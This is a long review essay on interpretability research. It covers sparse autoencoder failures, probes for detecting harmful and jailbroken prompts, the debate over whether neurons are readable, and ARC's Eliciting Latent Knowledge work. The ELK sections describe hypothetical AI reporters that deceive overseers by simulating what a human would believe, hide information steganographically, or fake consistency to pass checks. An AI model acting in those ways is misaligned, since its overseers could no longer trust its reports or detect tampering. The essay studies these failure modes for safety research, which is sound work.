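Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had seen with base64, can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants a single "starts with L" feature can combine the two. The paper also identifies a more serious problem, which it names absorption. A feature that seems to track a concept doesn't activate on some examples of it, because a more specific feature activates instead.

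The sparsity penalty can cause an SAE's "starts with S" feature to be zero on a word that starts with S. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation on "short" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two values of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. If the "short" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation exactly by itself with a value of √2, and the penalty is proportional to about 1.41. The "starts with S" feature then has to be zero on "short", or the reconstruction would include the S direction twice.

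Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial case with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE of the right size. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The features were perpendicular and so not in superposition, which means the error came from the method that researchers had adopted to undo superposition.

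The "short" example comes from a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" feature worked well on most words but didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. It was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the usual feature, but about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but made little difference once the S component had been removed from the feature.

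"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, hundreds in all. The average measured rate reached about 35% in some SAEs, though the measure depends on hand-set thresholds and the tests covered only first letters. Absorption matters most when someone wants to use a feature to detect a behavior. The examples on which a "deception" feature fires most strongly could all be correct, yet the feature could fail to fire on one kind of deception that has its own feature.

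Making the SAE larger tends to make absorption worse. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs in which going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for all seven designs but increased absorption for six. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which contains nested dictionaries. Very small SAEs instead merge features that often occur together.

### Different features from different random seeds

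A complete list of a model's features would be more convincing if independent attempts produced the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the SAEs' starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

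Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features, with about 33,000 features in each. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, on average about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so any single SAE probably misses meaningful features that another would find. Larger SAEs also overlapped less, whereas one would expect them to overlap more if SAEs were converging on a true list of features.

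The result depends on the kind of SAE. The older design, which penalizes the sum of feature values, was more consistent, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller SAEs had found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training also improved consistency. Shi and colleagues also describe later experiments in which the features that reappeared carried most of the useful information, while the others were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. Two SAEs can therefore contain much of the same information but divide it up differently. This is less worrying than if they had found unrelated things, but researchers should check a claim that no feature of some type takes part in a circuit against more than one SAE.

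Artificial data with known features allow a more direct test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The artificial features pointed in random directions and had no hierarchy, so the percentages probably don't carry over to language models. But the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

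According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the same study included a control on real models in which some of the SAE's weights were fixed at random values and the rest were trained. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, as judged by a language model, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In another study, SAEs with random decoder directions did much worse at controlling a known circuit. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, and tests that intervene on the model are more informative.

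### From one layer to the whole model

An SAE describes a single layer, but a language model's computation runs through many. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running total called the residual stream, then adds its own output. A feature can stay in the stream for many layers, and a separate SAE at each layer will find it again. Several layers may also compute a feature jointly. Anthropic raised this possibility, called superposition across layers, in January 2024.

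In October of that year, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads from and reconstructs several layers at once:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗxₗ + a)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

A crosscoder has separate encoder weights Eₗ and decoder weights Dₗ for each layer l, but all layers share the feature values f. In a hypothetical example, a crosscoder finds 3 features where separate SAEs find 13, which makes the circuit much simpler.

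Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, which means the layers share a lot of structure. But it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Many of its features spanned most of the layers, though the team noted that this doesn't prove superposition across layers, since one layer might produce a feature and the next might just amplify it. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that, on average, only one or two layers effectively determine whether a standard crosscoder's feature is active. So crosscoders, which were designed to find features that span layers, may be finding mostly single-layer ones.

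Crosscoders and SAEs describe what is in the activations, but explaining a circuit also requires showing how one feature produces another. A transcoder helps by predicting an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the layer's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined crosscoders and transcoders in a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones.

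The researchers trained a replacement for all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, using 10 million features. With it, the model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the team included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors can build up from layer to layer, and the replacement was too inaccurate to stand in for the original.

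Ameisen and colleagues deal with this one prompt at a time. For each prompt, they add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true one, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but only because the corrections make up the difference. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the corrections, called error nodes. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another. To test a graph, they change a feature and check whether the features downstream respond as the graph predicts, which they mostly do.

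The graphs have two important gaps. The first is that error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a graph can show that an error influenced the answer but not where the error came from. In the 18-layer model, about 39% of the influence from prompt to output passed through error nodes, compared with 63% when each layer had a separate transcoder.

The graphs also don't explain attention. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute a letter. "National" seems to do almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, which their method takes as given. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

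By this point, researchers were using "dark matter" for several different quantities. Shi and colleagues put four published results side by side:

| Model | What the figure measures | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of activations in a middle layer | Up to 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance of activations in layer 20, extrapolated to an unlimited number of features | 18.6% |
| 18-layer model | Influence in attribution graphs that passes through error nodes | 39% |
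| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the graph gave no satisfying insight | About 75% |

Nobody can convert one of these numbers into another. The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and the 18-layer model are similar only by coincidence, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku is the researchers' judgement about the prompts they tried. Researchers who plan to "halve the dark matter" need to specify which quantity they intend to halve.

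### Simple probes did better

All these measures concern how well SAEs describe a model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large collection of SAEs, reported testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step toward understanding models, SAEs should already help with some practical task.

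The competing method was a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that used only a few SAE features might depend on the concept of harm itself, while a probe that used all the activations might pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Researchers trained a linear probe and classifiers built on SAE features to detect harmful prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the prompts from other datasets. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training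 data. Classifiers with about 20 features did fit it and also did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the prompts from other datasets. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On new prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chat data. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered for recognising unfamiliar harmful requests.

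SAEs did help the team clean its data. One feature responded to question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this before the main comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe as well.

Other work supported the same conclusion and contributed to DeepMind's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE-based classifiers beat simpler methods on some datasets but did worse on average in every condition. Simpler methods could also find flaws in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough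 baseline.

Some SAE researchers questioned what these tests showed. Sam Marks, who had used SAE features to trace circuits, argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and that this hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the dataset's. A probe trained on the dataset's labels would then have an advantage, while an SAE could still be better for predicting what the model will do.

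A member of the DeepMind team replied that the change of view was based on several failed applications and the known defects of SAEs, and that a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Marks's objection is persuasive for the classifiers limited to a few features. But it doesn't explain why probes did worse on SAE reconstructions, because those probes could use everything the SAE preserved, and a perfect SAE would have lost no information.

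### Full understanding and practical use

Marks thought approximate interpretability could already be useful, and had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. But he accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features had good reason to be disappointed. Which of the new steps a plan needs depends on whether it aims for approximate interpretability or for such a list.

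A researcher who wants to guarantee that a model never does something has to deal with nearly all of these gaps, since the behaviour could be hidden in the reconstruction error, an absorbed feature or an unexplained attention pattern. An incomplete SAE is acceptable for generating ideas about why a model gave a strange answer, provided experiments on the model confirm them. A monitoring team needs a detector that works on unfamiliar cases, and so far a linear probe is often a better choice than an SAE when labelled examples are available.

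The tally below starts from Anthropic's optimistic October 2023 post. The dates show when each problem or method appeared in the work described above.

| Date | Step | Needed for full understanding | Needed for use | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Explain the error that larger SAEs don't remove | Yes | If the task depends on the lost information | Added |
| September 2024 | Prevent absorption | Yes | If a single feature serves as a detector | Added |
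| October 2024 | Recover features that span layers | Yes | For some circuits | Possible addition since January 2024, now firmer |
| January 2025 | Obtain features that don't depend on the random seed | Yes | Usually not | Possible addition |
| March 2025 | Account for attention in feature circuits | Yes | For some circuits | Expected from earlier work on attention |
| 2025 | Beat simple baselines on practical tasks | No | Yes | Belongs to a different goal |

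Absorption and missing information each clearly add a step. The DeepMind team, which had worked on SAEs itself, named both among the flaws that keep SAEs from capturing a model's true concepts, if such concepts exist. Whether dependence on the random seed adds a third step is more debatable, because a stable subspace may be enough even where individual features vary. Extracting features from a language model thus revealed two or three further steps within about 15 months and made one suspected step look more necessary. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed absorption, unstable features and unexplained error among the method's documented failures.

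## Whether dictionary learning was a necessary step

Absorption, unexplained error and unstable features are problems with dictionary learning, which researchers adopted because they couldn't read individual neurons. In 2026 several groups reported that neurons in current language models are much more readable than most people thought. If they are right, interpretability researchers can drop some of the steps that SAEs added, and may never have needed them.

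A step on a roadmap can also become unnecessary, either because someone finds a way around it or because the systems under study change so that the problem disappears. In both cases, researchers can't recover the time they have already spent on it.

### Where superposition could occur

The dispute depends partly on which numbers inside a transformer one looks at. At each position in a text, a layer adds its attention output a and its MLP output m to the running total r, the residual stream:

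r_new = r + a + m

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is the neuron's output vector, a fixed list of numbers. A neuron therefore always changes the residual stream along the same line, whatever input activated it.

Llama 3.1 8B, which two of the studies below use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Together, these roughly 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. The activations h₁ to hₙ don't have to overlap, because each neuron has its own coordinate. The MLP's nonlinear function also acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

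Superposition could be common in the residual stream and rare among MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this of well-trained networks that are close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a result from VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, which found fewer active components than neurons in a model's MLPs. This count is the most direct evidence of the four, though it could be too low if VPD misses components that are rarely active.

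Many researchers still think that networks encode more facts than they have components, and that they compute with facts stored this way. *Computation in superposition, two handcrafted models* takes this view, but acknowledges that there are few concrete examples of such computation.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a circuit made of neurons needs more parts than one made of SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which it should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron or feature contributed to this preference, kept the largest contributors, and set the others to their average values. Then they measured how much of the preference remained:

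faithfulness = (d_circuit − d_none) / (d_model − d_none)

Each d is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. The three values are measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the whole model intact. If they are 4.6, 1 and 5, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 90%. In a reverse test, the researchers averaged out only the circuit, which should remove nearly all of the preference for the correct verb.

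Neurons matched SAE features after two changes. Earlier work had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP output m. Using the activations h instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better method of estimating contributions, closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

The activations had been available all along, so part of the apparent advantage of SAEs in circuit research came from a weak baseline. Researchers who built classifiers on SAE features had run into the same problem.

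A small circuit can still be hard to read, since each of its 200 neurons could have several functions. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what neurons represented, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons for that question and hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

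That leaves 234 neurons outside the hand-picked set. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### New readings of old evidence

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 essay *Zoom In*. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the essay misinterpreted its main example of superposition, the car feature spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right shape.

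Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1 for the jumble in its late layers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With more modern architectural features, and the same size and training data, 99–100% were. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative can count as two poles with one function each. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2–4%.

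Most of the remaining mixtures seem to come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this neuron detects one thing or two depends on the definition, and the 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata advises treating the figure as a rough guide.

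Toy models were unlikely to reveal this pattern. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of superposition have used idealised data with sparse, uncorrelated features. If no two features are related, a neuron can't start with one feature and extend to a related one.

Cammarata's colleagues tried to rely less on judgements about what counts as one concept. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For each neuron, the team then traced which neurons drove it and which used its output, and grouped its firings by role. Most neurons had either one role or one that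 mattered far more than the rest.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a description can pass this test and still omit some of what the neuron does. Simulating the neuron's strong firings from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions work best for strong firings, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

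Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, which makes evidence from other groups more valuable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks about acquiring or partnering with the company, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases.

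Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which estimates the concepts a model is representing by averaging the effects of small changes inside it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Anthropic reported in October that noisy positions in the text can corrupt the J-lens's averages, so better tools may change this percentage. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning in most layers.

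Shone and Dunlap don't dispute that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. A clear view of a neuron's contribution may be enough for someone tracing how a model reached an answer, but it is less helpful for someone who wants an alarm that goes off only for password crackers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so switching from SAEs to neurons doesn't remove the advantage of simple probes for monitoring with labelled data.

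### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed per token also rose in the three other families of dense models, which have no router, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

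The study also counted the neurons again in the model Goodfire had tested. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because every token passes through it. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original count. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. Nobody has yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

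A full account would require reading far more neurons than explaining a single behavior does. The circuit of 200 neurons explains a choice between two forms of a verb, while the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. All 286,000 could still have clear functions, so these counts don't show that neurons are unreadable.

An average loss can also hide serious failures. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, and removing its weak activations affects one token in 100. If the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 330 in those cases, the average loss would rise by only 2.9%. Those cases could include a rare but dangerous behaviour.

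testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related objection to both Goodfire pieces. Explanations are most useful when they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the results depend heavily on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These are reasonable tests for a method meant to catch unexpected behaviour.

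Older evidence suggests that readable neurons can miss some of a network's features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps among the known ones, even in the model's well-studied early layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, another early image classifier, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Neither result settles the matter for current language models.

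*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the assumption that a direction has a fixed meaning. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward their own task, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated one. These vectors were optimised for these effects, so they may not resemble anything the model produces on its own. If they do, researchers will have to work out how meaning changes with strength, whether they use SAE features or the output vectors of neurons.

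### Counting a step that may be avoidable

The 2020 plan already included resolving polysemantic neurons, but doing it with SAEs led to several unforeseen steps. Some of these would be unnecessary if researchers used neurons instead.

| Step | With SAEs | With neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the error that larger SAEs don't remove | Required for full understanding | Removed, but weak activations raise a similar problem |
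| Prevent absorption | Required | Removed |
| Obtain features that don't depend on the SAE's random seed | Possibly required | Removed |
| Recover features that span layers | Required for full understanding | Probably easier |
| Account for attention | Required | Required, since RelP also holds attention patterns fixed |
| Make the analysis manageable for very large models | Required | Required |
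| Measure completeness | Required | Required |
| Group neurons into units that people can read | Not needed | Added |

If dictionary learning was never needed, absorption and the SAE's missing information are no longer problems that remain to be solved. A record of how long research takes should still include the time spent on them, because the next plan may also contain an unnecessary step.

Perhaps dictionary learning was needed for older models and older tools. If so, the additional steps were required when researchers found them, and a count should record them first as additions and later as removals. The original InceptionV1 design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, although even its least readable neurons each seem to have come to respond to related things. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs may have made neurons sparser. A research manager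 couldn't have relied on that change, and a future design could reverse it.

The remaining possibility is that neurons are good enough for tracing particular behaviours, but complete coverage still requires dictionary learning or something like it. In that case, researchers who want to guarantee that a model will never do something still need every step on the list, while those with more modest goals can skip the SAE steps.

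Using 2026 tools on older models would help show whether the models or the tools have changed. An obvious candidate is the one-layer language model from 2023 in which the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. Annotators could rescore its neurons with the same rubric, without knowing which tool produced each explanation. If the neurons are now readable, the field needed better tools for studying neurons more than it needed dictionary learning. But if reading them takes AI agents that didn't exist in 2023, SAEs were still a sensible choice at the time.

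Testing for complete coverage is harder. Researchers could simulate all of a model's neurons at once from their descriptions and measure the loss on ordinary and unusual texts. They could also plant rare behaviours in several models and give two teams equal time to find them, one using only neuron descriptions and the other also using SAE features. If the second team kept finding behaviours that the first missed, dictionary learning would still be a required step for complete coverage. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure with a labelling study, but even 100% would not show that the descriptions together account for everything the model does.

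The evidence so far favours dropping dictionary learning as a required step for tracing particular behaviours in current models. It should stay on the roadmap for complete coverage, marked as uncertain.

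## Eliciting latent knowledge: counterexamples that became new problems

Interpretability researchers found most of their missing steps by running experiments, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for its own through theoretical work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers nine ways of training a model to report what it knows and describes how each could fail.

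Their running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery while people watch the room through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next, given its current view and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

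Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it. To predict that video, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. This is the latent knowledge ARC wanted to extract.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can label the cases where the tampering is undetectable, so people would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of what happened, and hope it also answers the hard ones correctly.

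To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagined that the predictor and a person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

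A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and describes its position in the person's terms. A human simulator uses only the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe. Both give correct answers in the easy cases, so they score equally well in training, but the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the fake is good enough to fool a person watching the video. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. ARC set that problem aside by assuming perfect labels.

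This was one round of ARC's builder-breaker method. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible case in which it produces a bad reporter. The case doesn't have to be likely, but the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. The builder can reply that the case is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. A solution also has to be competitive, meaning it needs only a little more computation than training the same system without a reporter.

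### Better training data

The first remedy was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. An observer might check for three and miss the one the operator used, so a reporter that simulates the observer would get some answers wrong. The breaker then proposed a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all 100. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows. The training data therefore had to go beyond what unaided people understand.

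AI assistants could extend that understanding by doing science and explaining the results. ARC generously assumed that these assistants would be honest and would work as well as possible. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might give the network some knowledge using far less compute than any process that produces explanations. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. This added the requirement that people gain the predictor's knowledge using about as much compute as it took to train the predictor.

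The third remedy, imitative generalization, tries to meet this requirement by searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that gives the best predictions might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video extremely well and still not be able to tell whether the diamond was safe.

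Christiano and colleagues called the resulting problem ontology identification, which meant working out how the variables in an unfamiliar model correspond to human concepts. They expected a messier mismatch than the one between atoms and solid objects, and worried about cases in which a person wouldn't recognise the model's variables as concepts at all. They also couldn't tell whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. A manager who took those figures literally would have had to budget for 2 to 20 times the work of ontology identification alone.

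### Penalties on the human simulator

Since better data might never separate the two reporters, the builder turned to what goes on inside them. Most of the next strategies add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error on training questions + λ · penalty

With perfect labels, both reporters have the same error on the training questions, so training prefers whichever has the smaller penalty.

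The simplest candidate was a penalty on complexity. A human simulator contains a whole model of a human, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size, while the translator can grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters, and the translator needs 1 million for a small predictor and 50 million for an enormous one. The penalty then favours the translator for the small predictor but the simulator for the enormous one, so it works only if the translator stays simpler than the simulator as predictors grow.

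A penalty on computation time looked better. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The breaker pointed out that the training questions might not require much reasoning, so simulation could still be fast. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because some, such as decoding an encrypted message, could be too hard for both reporters. Training would need questions that take much more computation to answer by simulation than by translation. ARC thought a clever dataset might provide them but left the problem open.

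The builder's next idea was to penalise dependence on downstream variables, which the predictor calculates late. The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, while the translator can stop once the predictor has calculated what happened to the diamond.

The breaker responded with a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor can't yet predict whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter trained to answer early would output "safe" at that point. The penalty therefore also has to work when people's beliefs can be predicted before the facts can.

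The builder also proposed to penalise the simulator for working with many predictors. It can do so because it needs only the video, while a translator depends on where one particular predictor stores each fact. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsensical answers when attached to any other. If the predictor applies a few simple laws to a vast number of atoms, the description is short and the check adds little to the simulator. The penalty would have to work even for predictors that are simple to describe but take a huge amount of computation to run.

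Finally, people could compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report it only in that one, which looks suspicious. The breaker suggested that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent under any checks people can apply. The builder would then have to show that faking consistency takes more computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the breaker's argument was "very far from watertight".

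None of the five penalties favoured the direct translator in every case the breaker could construct, so ontology identification was still unsolved at the end of the sequence.

### What the number of counterexamples measures

ARC was looking for counterexamples on purpose, so the number it found reflects how long and how skilfully it searched as well as how hard the problem is. An interpretability team that finds three new problems while trying to get something working has learned something different from a theory team that finds three while trying to break its own ideas.

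The counterexamples also overlap. Most of those against penalties rely on the possibility that simulating a person might be easier than translating the predictor. Treating each as a separate required step would count much of the difficulty several times.

ARC attached a forecast to the work, which is unusual in this field. It hoped that by the end of 2022 it would either be much closer to a solution or clearly understand what makes the problem difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook. ARC's forecast is hard to score because a long list of failures could count as a clearer understanding of the difficulty.

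### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC offered outsiders prizes for proposals on ELK. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None of the proposals solved ELK, but a proposal could win a prize if ARC judged that it overcame all the counterexamples listed so far.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the submissions into families by the counterexample that defeats them. The largest family of winners, with 16 entries, proposed training a reporter whose answers would be useful to another AI system. The idea was that honest answers carry useful information in an especially simple form. The counterexample was steganography. A reporter could hide information for the other system in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on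 the dark side of the moon. A working version would have to remove every such channel, including less obvious ones like answers about whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

One winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the predictor's state changes slightly. This fails if the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning.

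Three winning entries proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that each reporter needed only a small update from the last. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that develops a second, completely different way of predicting the world. The reporter then needs a new translation, and learning to simulate a person instead may be a smaller change.

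Some proposals that received honourable mentions tried to recognise the human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. The breaker responded with an obfuscated simulator, scrambled so that nobody can recognise what it does or adapt it to another task. Obfuscation came up again years later in ARC's work on a different approach.

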